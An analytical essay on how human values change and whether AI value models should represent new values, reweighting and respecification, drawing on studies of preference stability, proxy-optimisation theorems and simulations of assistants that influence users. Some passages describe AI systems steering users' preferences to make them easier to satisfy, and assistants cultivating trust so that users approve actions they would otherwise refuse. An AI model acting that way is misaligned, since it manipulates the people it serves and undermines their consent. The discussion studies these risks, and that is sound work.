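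People changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, relied on more features or took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty alone does not show this, because random noise can reverse a close decision more easily than a clear one.

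To find out whether people's weights had changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Agreement between two models of the same person tended to be slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (a correlation of −0.12). With only 60 answers per session, two models would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed. But there is no obvious reason for estimation errors to grow with the time between sessions, so the decline, though small, is better evidence of real change than the disagreement alone.

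The researchers then divided people at the median for the stability of their answers and of their models:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the feature most important to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they used a wider range of features at first |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
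| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The importance of the features shifted a good deal between sessions |

For the last group, the reported correlation between session number and total shift in importance is 0.74. This is less impressive than it looks because the total adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can only grow. People in this group also answered faster than the third group, which suggests that some of them were deliberating less rather than revising their values.

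Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of models to predict the choices. Two were neural networks fitted to each person separately. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers. The network that scored each patient had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but GPT-2 made more errors than the other models in every group.

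Predictions for the least stable people also got worse with time in three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained the scoring network. Their regression for the first session implies that the error rate rose modestly within days, from roughly 27% ten questions after training to 30% after a hundred.

How developers should respond depends on why people's answers changed. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers more trustworthy, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, which suits a real change of mind, while others are designed to withstand inconsistent answers, which suits noise. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone do not reveal enough about people's reasons to show which explanation is right.

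The study could detect changes in the weights of the eight features but not the addition of a new consideration. If a participant came to think between sessions that past kidney donors should have priority, her answers could not show this, because no description mentioned past donations. The neural networks could represent new ways of combining the eight features but not a feature outside that set.

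A new consideration could also look like a change in weights. A participant might decide that ranking patients by how many hours they can work is unfair to disabled people. Her choices would then depend less on working hours, but they would not show whether she cared less about work, had acquired a new value, or had concluded that fairness, which she had always valued, rules out using this feature. Asking her about other criteria that disadvantage disabled people would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

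### How to detect a missing consideration

One of Dietrich and List's axioms can be used to test for missing considerations. Under this axiom, a person is indifferent between two options with the same salient properties. So if someone consistently prefers one of two options that score the same on every listed value, the list or a scoring rule is probably incomplete.

This test works only if the options differ in ways that the developers have not recorded. Two kidney patients with the same eight features would have had identical descriptions, so participants would have had nothing else to respond to. Two real wind farms with the same scores differ in many other ways, and if researchers show people maps, photographs and planning documents along with the scores, people could react to something that nobody thought to put in the model.

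Developers can also look for people who choose an option that is worse on every listed value, as the council did when it chose wind. One such choice proves little, because people make mistakes. If someone makes this mistake 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making it at least three times in five attempts is a little under 1%. Among 404 people, three or four would still make it that often by accident. The evidence is much stronger if many people make the same surprising choice.

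A third method is to examine where a model's predictions fail. If the errors cluster around wind farms near wetlands, wetlands or something that tends to be near them probably matter to people. This works only if the developers can sort the options by something the model does not already use. It also fails if another part of the model accounts for the missing value's effect, as "comfort" may have done for the Swiss travellers. If the farms near wetlands are also the cheapest, a model that leaves out wetlands may fit their unpopularity by giving affordability less weight. Developers would need to include some expensive farms near wetlands, or cheap ones elsewhere, to separate the effect of wetlands from that of price.

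The guided topic model that the Delft researchers used requires someone to name values in advance, but researchers can also search for values in what people write without doing so. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes studies in which researchers group similar passages from social media or conversations with AI systems and label the groups afterwards. This approach can reproduce cultural and social biases in the texts, and whoever labels the groups may give a new concern an old name. For example, they might label a group of complaints about wind farms "protecting nature" even if the residents were objecting to something else.

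### What people's reasons add to their choices

It is often quicker to ask people why they changed their minds. Two council members might vote for the same wind farm for different reasons. One says that gas is expensive once you include what the town pays for flood defences, so she has probably revised what she counts as a cost. The other is applying a different standard if he says that the town has no right to leave its grandchildren a ruined climate.

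People's accounts of their reasons are not always accurate. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to rate and rank the eight features and describe their strategy. According to the models, those with the most stable answers tended to use few features, but they reported that more features mattered. They may have overstated how much they considered, or the additional features may have mattered only in close cases, which can be rare among random pairs.

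Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing each person pairs of patients who are equal on the features she relied on most. Suppose she says that dependent children matter. If she ignores them even when the two patients are otherwise alike, her account was probably wrong. If she consistently chooses the patient with more children, the model had underestimated a minor consideration.

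People may also give the reasons they expect others to approve of, as happens under pluralistic ignorance. A secret ballot between a cheap plant and a sustainable one would help show whether council members who cite sustainability in public also care about it in private.

Knowing people's reasons is most useful for predicting choices they have not yet made. The council member who mentioned her grandchildren should prefer the wind farm that spares the wetland, and perhaps also a limit on fishing that leaves enough fish for later generations. The member who mentioned flood defences has no such reason to support the limit. The developers could never learn this difference from votes on power stations alone, however many they collected.

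## Whether a value model must represent all three kinds

Suppose developers learn that one council member has adopted a new value while another has redefined a cost. They still have to decide whether their model needs to represent the difference. A model that can add values and revise its scoring rules takes more data and more work than one that only refits a few weights. The argument for building it has four premises:

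1. New values emerge, existing values gain or lose weight, and people respecify values they already hold.
2. AI systems stay in use while these changes occur.
3. If a system's value model cannot express a change, the system will misjudge what people want afterwards.
4. Such misjudgements are costly.

If all four are true, developers have good reason to make a value model capable of representing all three kinds of change.

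### How well the first three premises hold up

Few people would deny the first premise for reweighting or respecification. The emergence of new values is rarer, and Schwartz's theory rules it out. If a society acquires a new value only once in a generation, developers of a system that will run for two years could reasonably ignore emergence.

Although many AI systems have short lives compared with power grids, a new system often reuses the previous system's list of values, and such lists can last for decades. Schwartz published his ten values in 1992, and in 2025 Tzeng and Dignum still recommended his theory as a starting point for building values into AI systems. Requirements can also change suddenly. A program that advised farmers would have needed the new rule as soon as the EU's ban on battery cages took effect.

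The third premise has exceptions. If the cleanest power stations were always the cheapest, a model that ignored sustainability would still recommend the stations people wanted. Leaving out a value matters only when it and the listed values favour different options. Such conflicts may be uncommon among the options people ordinarily face, but a system that searches for the highest possible score will tend to find them, because it can often score higher on the listed values by sacrificing one that its model omits.

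### What an outdated objective can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved an early theorem about this kind of sacrifice. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Her utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising indefinitely. A robot maximises a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

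They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the result holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it.

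One of their examples is a system that ranks posts for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system maximises only the first two, reducing the other two equally, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so anyone who checked early would have thought the system was a success. Utility then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

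The loss in this example is moderate because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. It could be disastrous only if an omitted attribute could get much worse, as people's health can.

The person in the theorem has fixed values, but the result is also relevant to the emergence of new values. When people begin to care about something new, a once-complete list of their values becomes incomplete, and a system that keeps optimising that list is in the same position as the theorem's robot.

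Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed two remedies. If the robot leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most to them at the time, provided the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than they can react. Both remedies are harder to apply to a new value because people cannot deliberately protect an attribute they have not thought of. A robot that changed as little as possible might still protect it by accident.

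The theorem covers only proxies that leave something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also examines when maximising a proxy does harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) credit Neth with the point that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than people's real values.

Cross and colleagues then proved that even if such a proxy rises with every attribute people care about, it can trade them off so badly that the system ends up at the point on the Pareto frontier that people like least. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which raising one attribute would mean lowering another. For example, a program that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A system with outdated weights could make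 a similar mistake.

Cross and colleagues' other results are closer to a failure to keep up with respecification. In one example, a program controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. Its scores match people's exactly for three settings, but it gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They also show that in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however small a disagreement the developers allow. A model's scoring rule can therefore be right almost everywhere and still lead to disaster if people have revised how they score a few situations and the model does not reflect the change.

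As Cross and colleagues emphasise, these results show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce them. Many outdated weights do little harm because the old and new weights rank the same option first.

The harm also depends on how capable the system is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that pursuing a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, even one learned from people's choices, tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid that acted at random would probably not get a single code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

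Another way to reduce the risk is to limit how far a system departs from familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that when a proxy correlates with the true reward, the gain in true reward over a base policy (the system's starting behaviour) is at least the proxy reward minus a regularisation term, which is roughly a penalty for departing from that behaviour. In some cases, this guaranteed gain cannot rise above zero even though a better policy exists. A change in values could also weaken the correlation that the guarantee depends on.

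The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for capable systems that optimise hard with little supervision. If a program ranks three holiday flats for someone who will look at all of them anyway, leaving out a value does little harm.

### An assistant that holds its user back

An outdated value model can also do harm by influencing people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant.

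Three lists of numbers describe each pair. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, the values change as follows:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The α term moves people's values towards the assistant's model of those values, since people who rely on an assistant may absorb the outlook behind its advice. The w term represents learning from experience. The second equation updates the assistant's model at the rate λ.

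Suppose conditions drift at a steady speed v. Eventually, the user's values V and the assistant's model M also move at that speed. Since M moves at speed λ(V − M), it trails V by a constant gap of v/λ. The strength of the assistant's influence, α, does not affect this gap, but it does affect how far the user trails behind conditions, which is (α + λ)v/(λw).

By default, the simulations use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The assistant's model is then 10 time steps behind the user, and the user is 40 steps behind conditions. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 20 steps behind.

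Users may not notice the delay. In the model, their reliance on the assistant depends on how close M is to V, even if both are far from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They also simulated sudden changes in conditions and found that recovery times rose sharply when influence was strong (α above 0.25) and updating was slow (λ below 0.1).

The simulations use 60 dimensions. Of these, 40 represent values that matter throughout society, and 20 represent values of particular groups. People can move along a dimension, which is most similar to reweighting. But the number of dimensions is fixed, so no new value can emerge. The model also has no rules for how a value applies, so people can't respecify one.

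The equations can also describe a new value. The following extension is an addition to Tomašev and colleagues' work, not one of their results. Suppose everyone starts at zero on a new dimension, along which conditions begin to drift at speed v. The assistant's model has no place for the value, so M stays at zero. The assistant may still influence the user, for instance by recommending electricity suppliers as though sustainability counted for nothing. The first equation then becomes

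dV/dt = −αV + w(vt − V)

In the long run, V moves at a speed of wv/(α + w). With the default settings, this is 0.05/0.15, or a third, of v, so the user falls further behind the drift over time. If the assistant has no influence on this dimension, the user keeps pace with the drift and lags by a constant v/w.

| Assistant's model on the new dimension | User's eventual speed | User's lag after 300 steps |
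|---|---|---|
| Follows the user and influences her | v | About 40v |
| Stays at zero and influences her | v/3 | About 202v |
| Has no influence on her | v | About 20v |

If conditions eventually stop changing, a user whose assistant follows her will catch up completely, but a user whose assistant stays at zero will get only a third of the way.

An assistant with no influence on the new dimension holds the user back less than one that follows her after a delay. Leaving a value out of the model therefore does harm mainly when the assistant advises her as if the value did not matter. The assistant could avoid much of this harm by describing each supplier and leaving the choice to her.

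The exact fraction means little because Tomašev and colleagues chose the simulation's settings rather than estimating them from people's behaviour. The equations also treat E as the right direction of change, which is a more serious limitation. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that kept to a user's older values might benefit her.

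### The case for a closed list

Some developers may accept that values change but deny that their models need to add new ones. Research in many countries supports Schwartz's list of ten values, and developers who use the same list everywhere can compare countries and decades. A short list also needs less data than one that can grow. A model that added a value whenever its predictions failed might add one for every run of careless answers.

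A model with a closed list of values can also reproduce choices that came from a new value, if its scoring rules can use the relevant facts. For example, developers who never add sustainability can lower a coal plant's score on universalism, much as the town council lowered gas's score on affordability. On this view, developers need adjustable weights and scoring rules, but they never need to add a value.

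This works for choices people have already made, but less well for new ones. Suppose people become more concerned about nature, and developers respond by giving more weight to universalism. Universalism also covers the welfare of all people, so the model will predict more support for foreign aid too, even though that support may not have grown. The developers could instead rewrite the scoring rule for power stations, but they would have to do the same for fishing, mining and packaging, because nothing in the model would connect these cases. To connect them, they would have to give the environment its own score and weight, which would in effect make it a new value.

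Tzeng and Dignum do not consider the list sufficient either. In one of their examples, environmental awareness grows and an AI system has to put sustainability above other values. It could do so only if its model already included sustainability in some form.

A closed list is easiest to defend when developers know all the relevant considerations and the system makes a narrow range of decisions. Even then, the system needs weights and scoring rules that can change, so defenders of a closed list disagree with the four-premise argument only about emergence.

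### The case for regular retraining

Developers who frequently retrain their models may not need to know which kind of change has occurred, because an ordinary reward model can learn to predict people's new choices regardless.

Tomašev and colleagues' equations partly support this view. If the assistant updated its model ten times as fast, with λ = 1, its gap to the user would shrink from 10 steps to 1. The user's own lag would shrink from 40 steps to 22, close to the 20 steps it would be without any influence. But the researchers caution that rapid adjustments could cause undesirable oscillations.

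*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first released in December 2025) argues that retraining cannot keep up when concepts change, because "the preference data is expressed in the old conceptual vocabulary". For example, developers may train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, and the system may later produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. These explanations are transparent in the sense of being clear but not in the sense of being faithful, and the original training data do not distinguish the two senses.

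New data may have the same defect, depending on their form. More choices between the same fixed descriptions, as in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, would not reveal a new consideration, and neither would questionnaires with fixed answers. But people also write complaints, reviews and letters, and they coin words when existing ones are inadequate, as with "greenwashing" in the 1980s. A language model retrained on recent texts can learn such a word and the cases people apply it to.

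The example of transparency may also depend less on vocabulary than Spizzirri suggests. People have long known that a politician's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so they could already distinguish a clear explanation from an honest one. They lack a way to see which of a system's explanations are faithful. Developers could test this by showing some raters only the explanations and giving others evidence of how the system reached its answers as well. If training on only the second group's ratings made a model favor faithful explanations, the first group lacked information rather than a concept.

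Spizzirri's other example, consent, is a harder case for retraining. An assistant asks users to approve important actions, but it has also cultivated their trust, so they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The concept is again an old one, since courts have long recognised undue influence. But here the new data come from people the assistant has already influenced, so retraining on their approvals would make the model more confident that they had freely agreed.

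Spizzirri accepts that continual updating is an improvement, but objects that each round of retraining produces only a "fresher dead snapshot". Even a model that adjusts continuously usually adjusts towards a fixed objective. A full solution would be a system whose values, and the concepts behind them, form through continuing interaction with people. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one.

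Less ambitiously, developers can revise the list of values and recorded features between training rounds. The model would still be fixed between revisions, but the v/λ formula suggests that the resulting error would shrink as revisions became more frequent.

Retraining can therefore replace explicit representation when the new data already contain what people have come to care about. Otherwise, developers have to collect different data, and they need some idea of how people's values have changed to know what to collect.

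### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

A model that follows every change in people's values will also follow changes engineered by others, such as an advertiser, a government or the AI system's developer. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. They also cite work suggesting that a system trained to satisfy people's preferences can gain an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Anyone worried about such influence might prefer a fixed value model, even if it makes more mistakes.

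Influence is not always bad, though. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a study by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. The study measured beliefs rather than values, but few people would object to a comparable change in values if good arguments caused it.

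In the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A fixed value model may reduce the risk of causing illegitimate changes, but it increases the risk of preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann illustrates the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change with two people who come to love jazz, one in an acceptable way and the other in a problematic way. Since both end up with the same value, the difference must lie in how they acquired it. She proposes judging legitimacy by how much people determine the change themselves, but accepts that people will disagree about particular cases.

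Because this criterion concerns the process rather than the result, it cuts across the three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | People largely determine it themselves | People have little say in it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Hungry neighbours try sharing food and gradually adopt justice as a standard | A company that runs a town's only school teaches children to judge people by their loyalty to the company |
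| Reweighting | After an accident, someone thinks for months and decides to put family before career | A news feed full of rare crimes frightens people into putting security first |
| Respecification | Legislators revise the rules for hen housing after reading new research | Users of a fitness app gradually come to treat health as a daily number of steps |

The fitness app is an example of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified metric replaces a complex value. Neth gives similar examples, such as measuring education by test scores and research quality by citations. Using a metric can be legitimate. Someone who counts steps for a month, knowing that health involves much more, can easily stop if her knees begin to hurt.

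The kind of change affects how people can check its legitimacy. After a respecification, they can ask whether the new rule serves the general value. If a doctor tells the app's user that 15,000 steps a day are bad for her knees, she can recognise that the objection is based on her own concern for health. A reweighting is harder to check, because any change looks worse by the old weights and better by the new ones. The emergence of a new value may be hardest to check, since people have no earlier version of it to consult.

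Developers could also tell people what had influenced them and ask whether they still endorsed the change. A reader who learned that her news feed had shown her every burglary in the country might decide that she had been too worried about security. This test would not catch every case, because the pupils of the company school might also have learned to approve of their schooling.

The danger of manipulation is a good reason not to act on every change in values, but developers can represent a change in a model without acting on it. They can notice that a company has taught people a new value only if the model, or some other record, can express that value. They could then record when it appeared and who promoted it, and wait before letting it affect decisions. In a model that could express only new weights, the company's influence might appear as a harmless rise in the importance of tradition.

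Ammann warns that spelling out values too precisely can make it harder for people to keep exploring them. If a value model showed its users a daily score for kindness, some might start to pursue the score.

### Adaptability, flexibility in use and value robustness

The three remedies that van der Weij and colleagues recommend for products in general also apply to value models. In an adaptable value model, developers can add values and features and rewrite scoring rules. Adaptability is the only one of the three that can fully accommodate an unforeseen value, but someone must first notice and describe that value.

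A value model that is flexible in use could show how each option scores on each value, so that users could apply their own weights or ignore the scores. This handles reweighting well. It also gives users some protection when a new value emerges, because they can consider that value themselves, like the user who chooses a supplier from a neutral description. But it offers little protection if the system acts without asking them.

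To make a design value-robust, designers work out several sets of values that people might come to hold, then look for the option that scores best on average across all of them. Suppose the town council's planners consider three ways of judging the gas plant and the wind farm:

| Way of judging | Gas plant | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability and reliability, weighted equally | 0.85 | 0.60 |
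| The same, with climate damage counted as a cost | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sustainability 0.5, affordability and reliability 0.25 each | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.65 |

Wind is the more robust choice, although gas is much better by the council's original standard. If the planners had not considered the last standard, gas would have won by 0.70 to 0.60, so the result depends on which standards they consider.

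Van der Weij and colleagues suggest two ways to widen that range. Designers can write scenarios in which they describe current morality, imagine the controversies a technology might cause, and consider how people might resolve them. They can also try the technology on a small scale first, since some value changes come from experiences that nobody can have before using it.

| Remedy | Emergence | Reweighting | Respecification |
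|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Yes, once someone has described the value | Yes | Yes |
| Flexibility in use | Partly, if people make the final choice | Yes | Partly, if people make the final choice |
| Value robustness | Only if someone anticipated the value | Yes, within the range considered | Yes, within the range considered |

Value robustness also makes an AI system less likely to sacrifice everything else to one set of values, because the system looks for options that are good enough under several sets. Cross and colleagues recommend a related method, the quantiliser, which picks an action from a top fraction of the possible actions instead of always taking the best one. It too makes extreme sacrifices less likely, but neither method guarantees that an omitted value will survive.

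As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions, while also speeding up the assistant's learning. Users adapted faster under this scheme in their simulation of a sudden shock. But a real assistant could not observe which values suit current conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that developers would have to rely on indirect signals.

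The remedies can also conflict. Van der Weij and colleagues note that making a product technically robust, so that it keeps working in unforeseen circumstances, may make it less adaptable. Adaptability makes manipulation easier, because anyone who can edit a value model, or flood it with data, can change what the system pursues. A value-robust system is harder to manipulate, but for the same reason it responds more slowly to legitimate changes. Developers of a widely used assistant could let anyone propose a new value and have the assistant mention it to users straight away, but let the value affect the assistant's decisions only after public debate.
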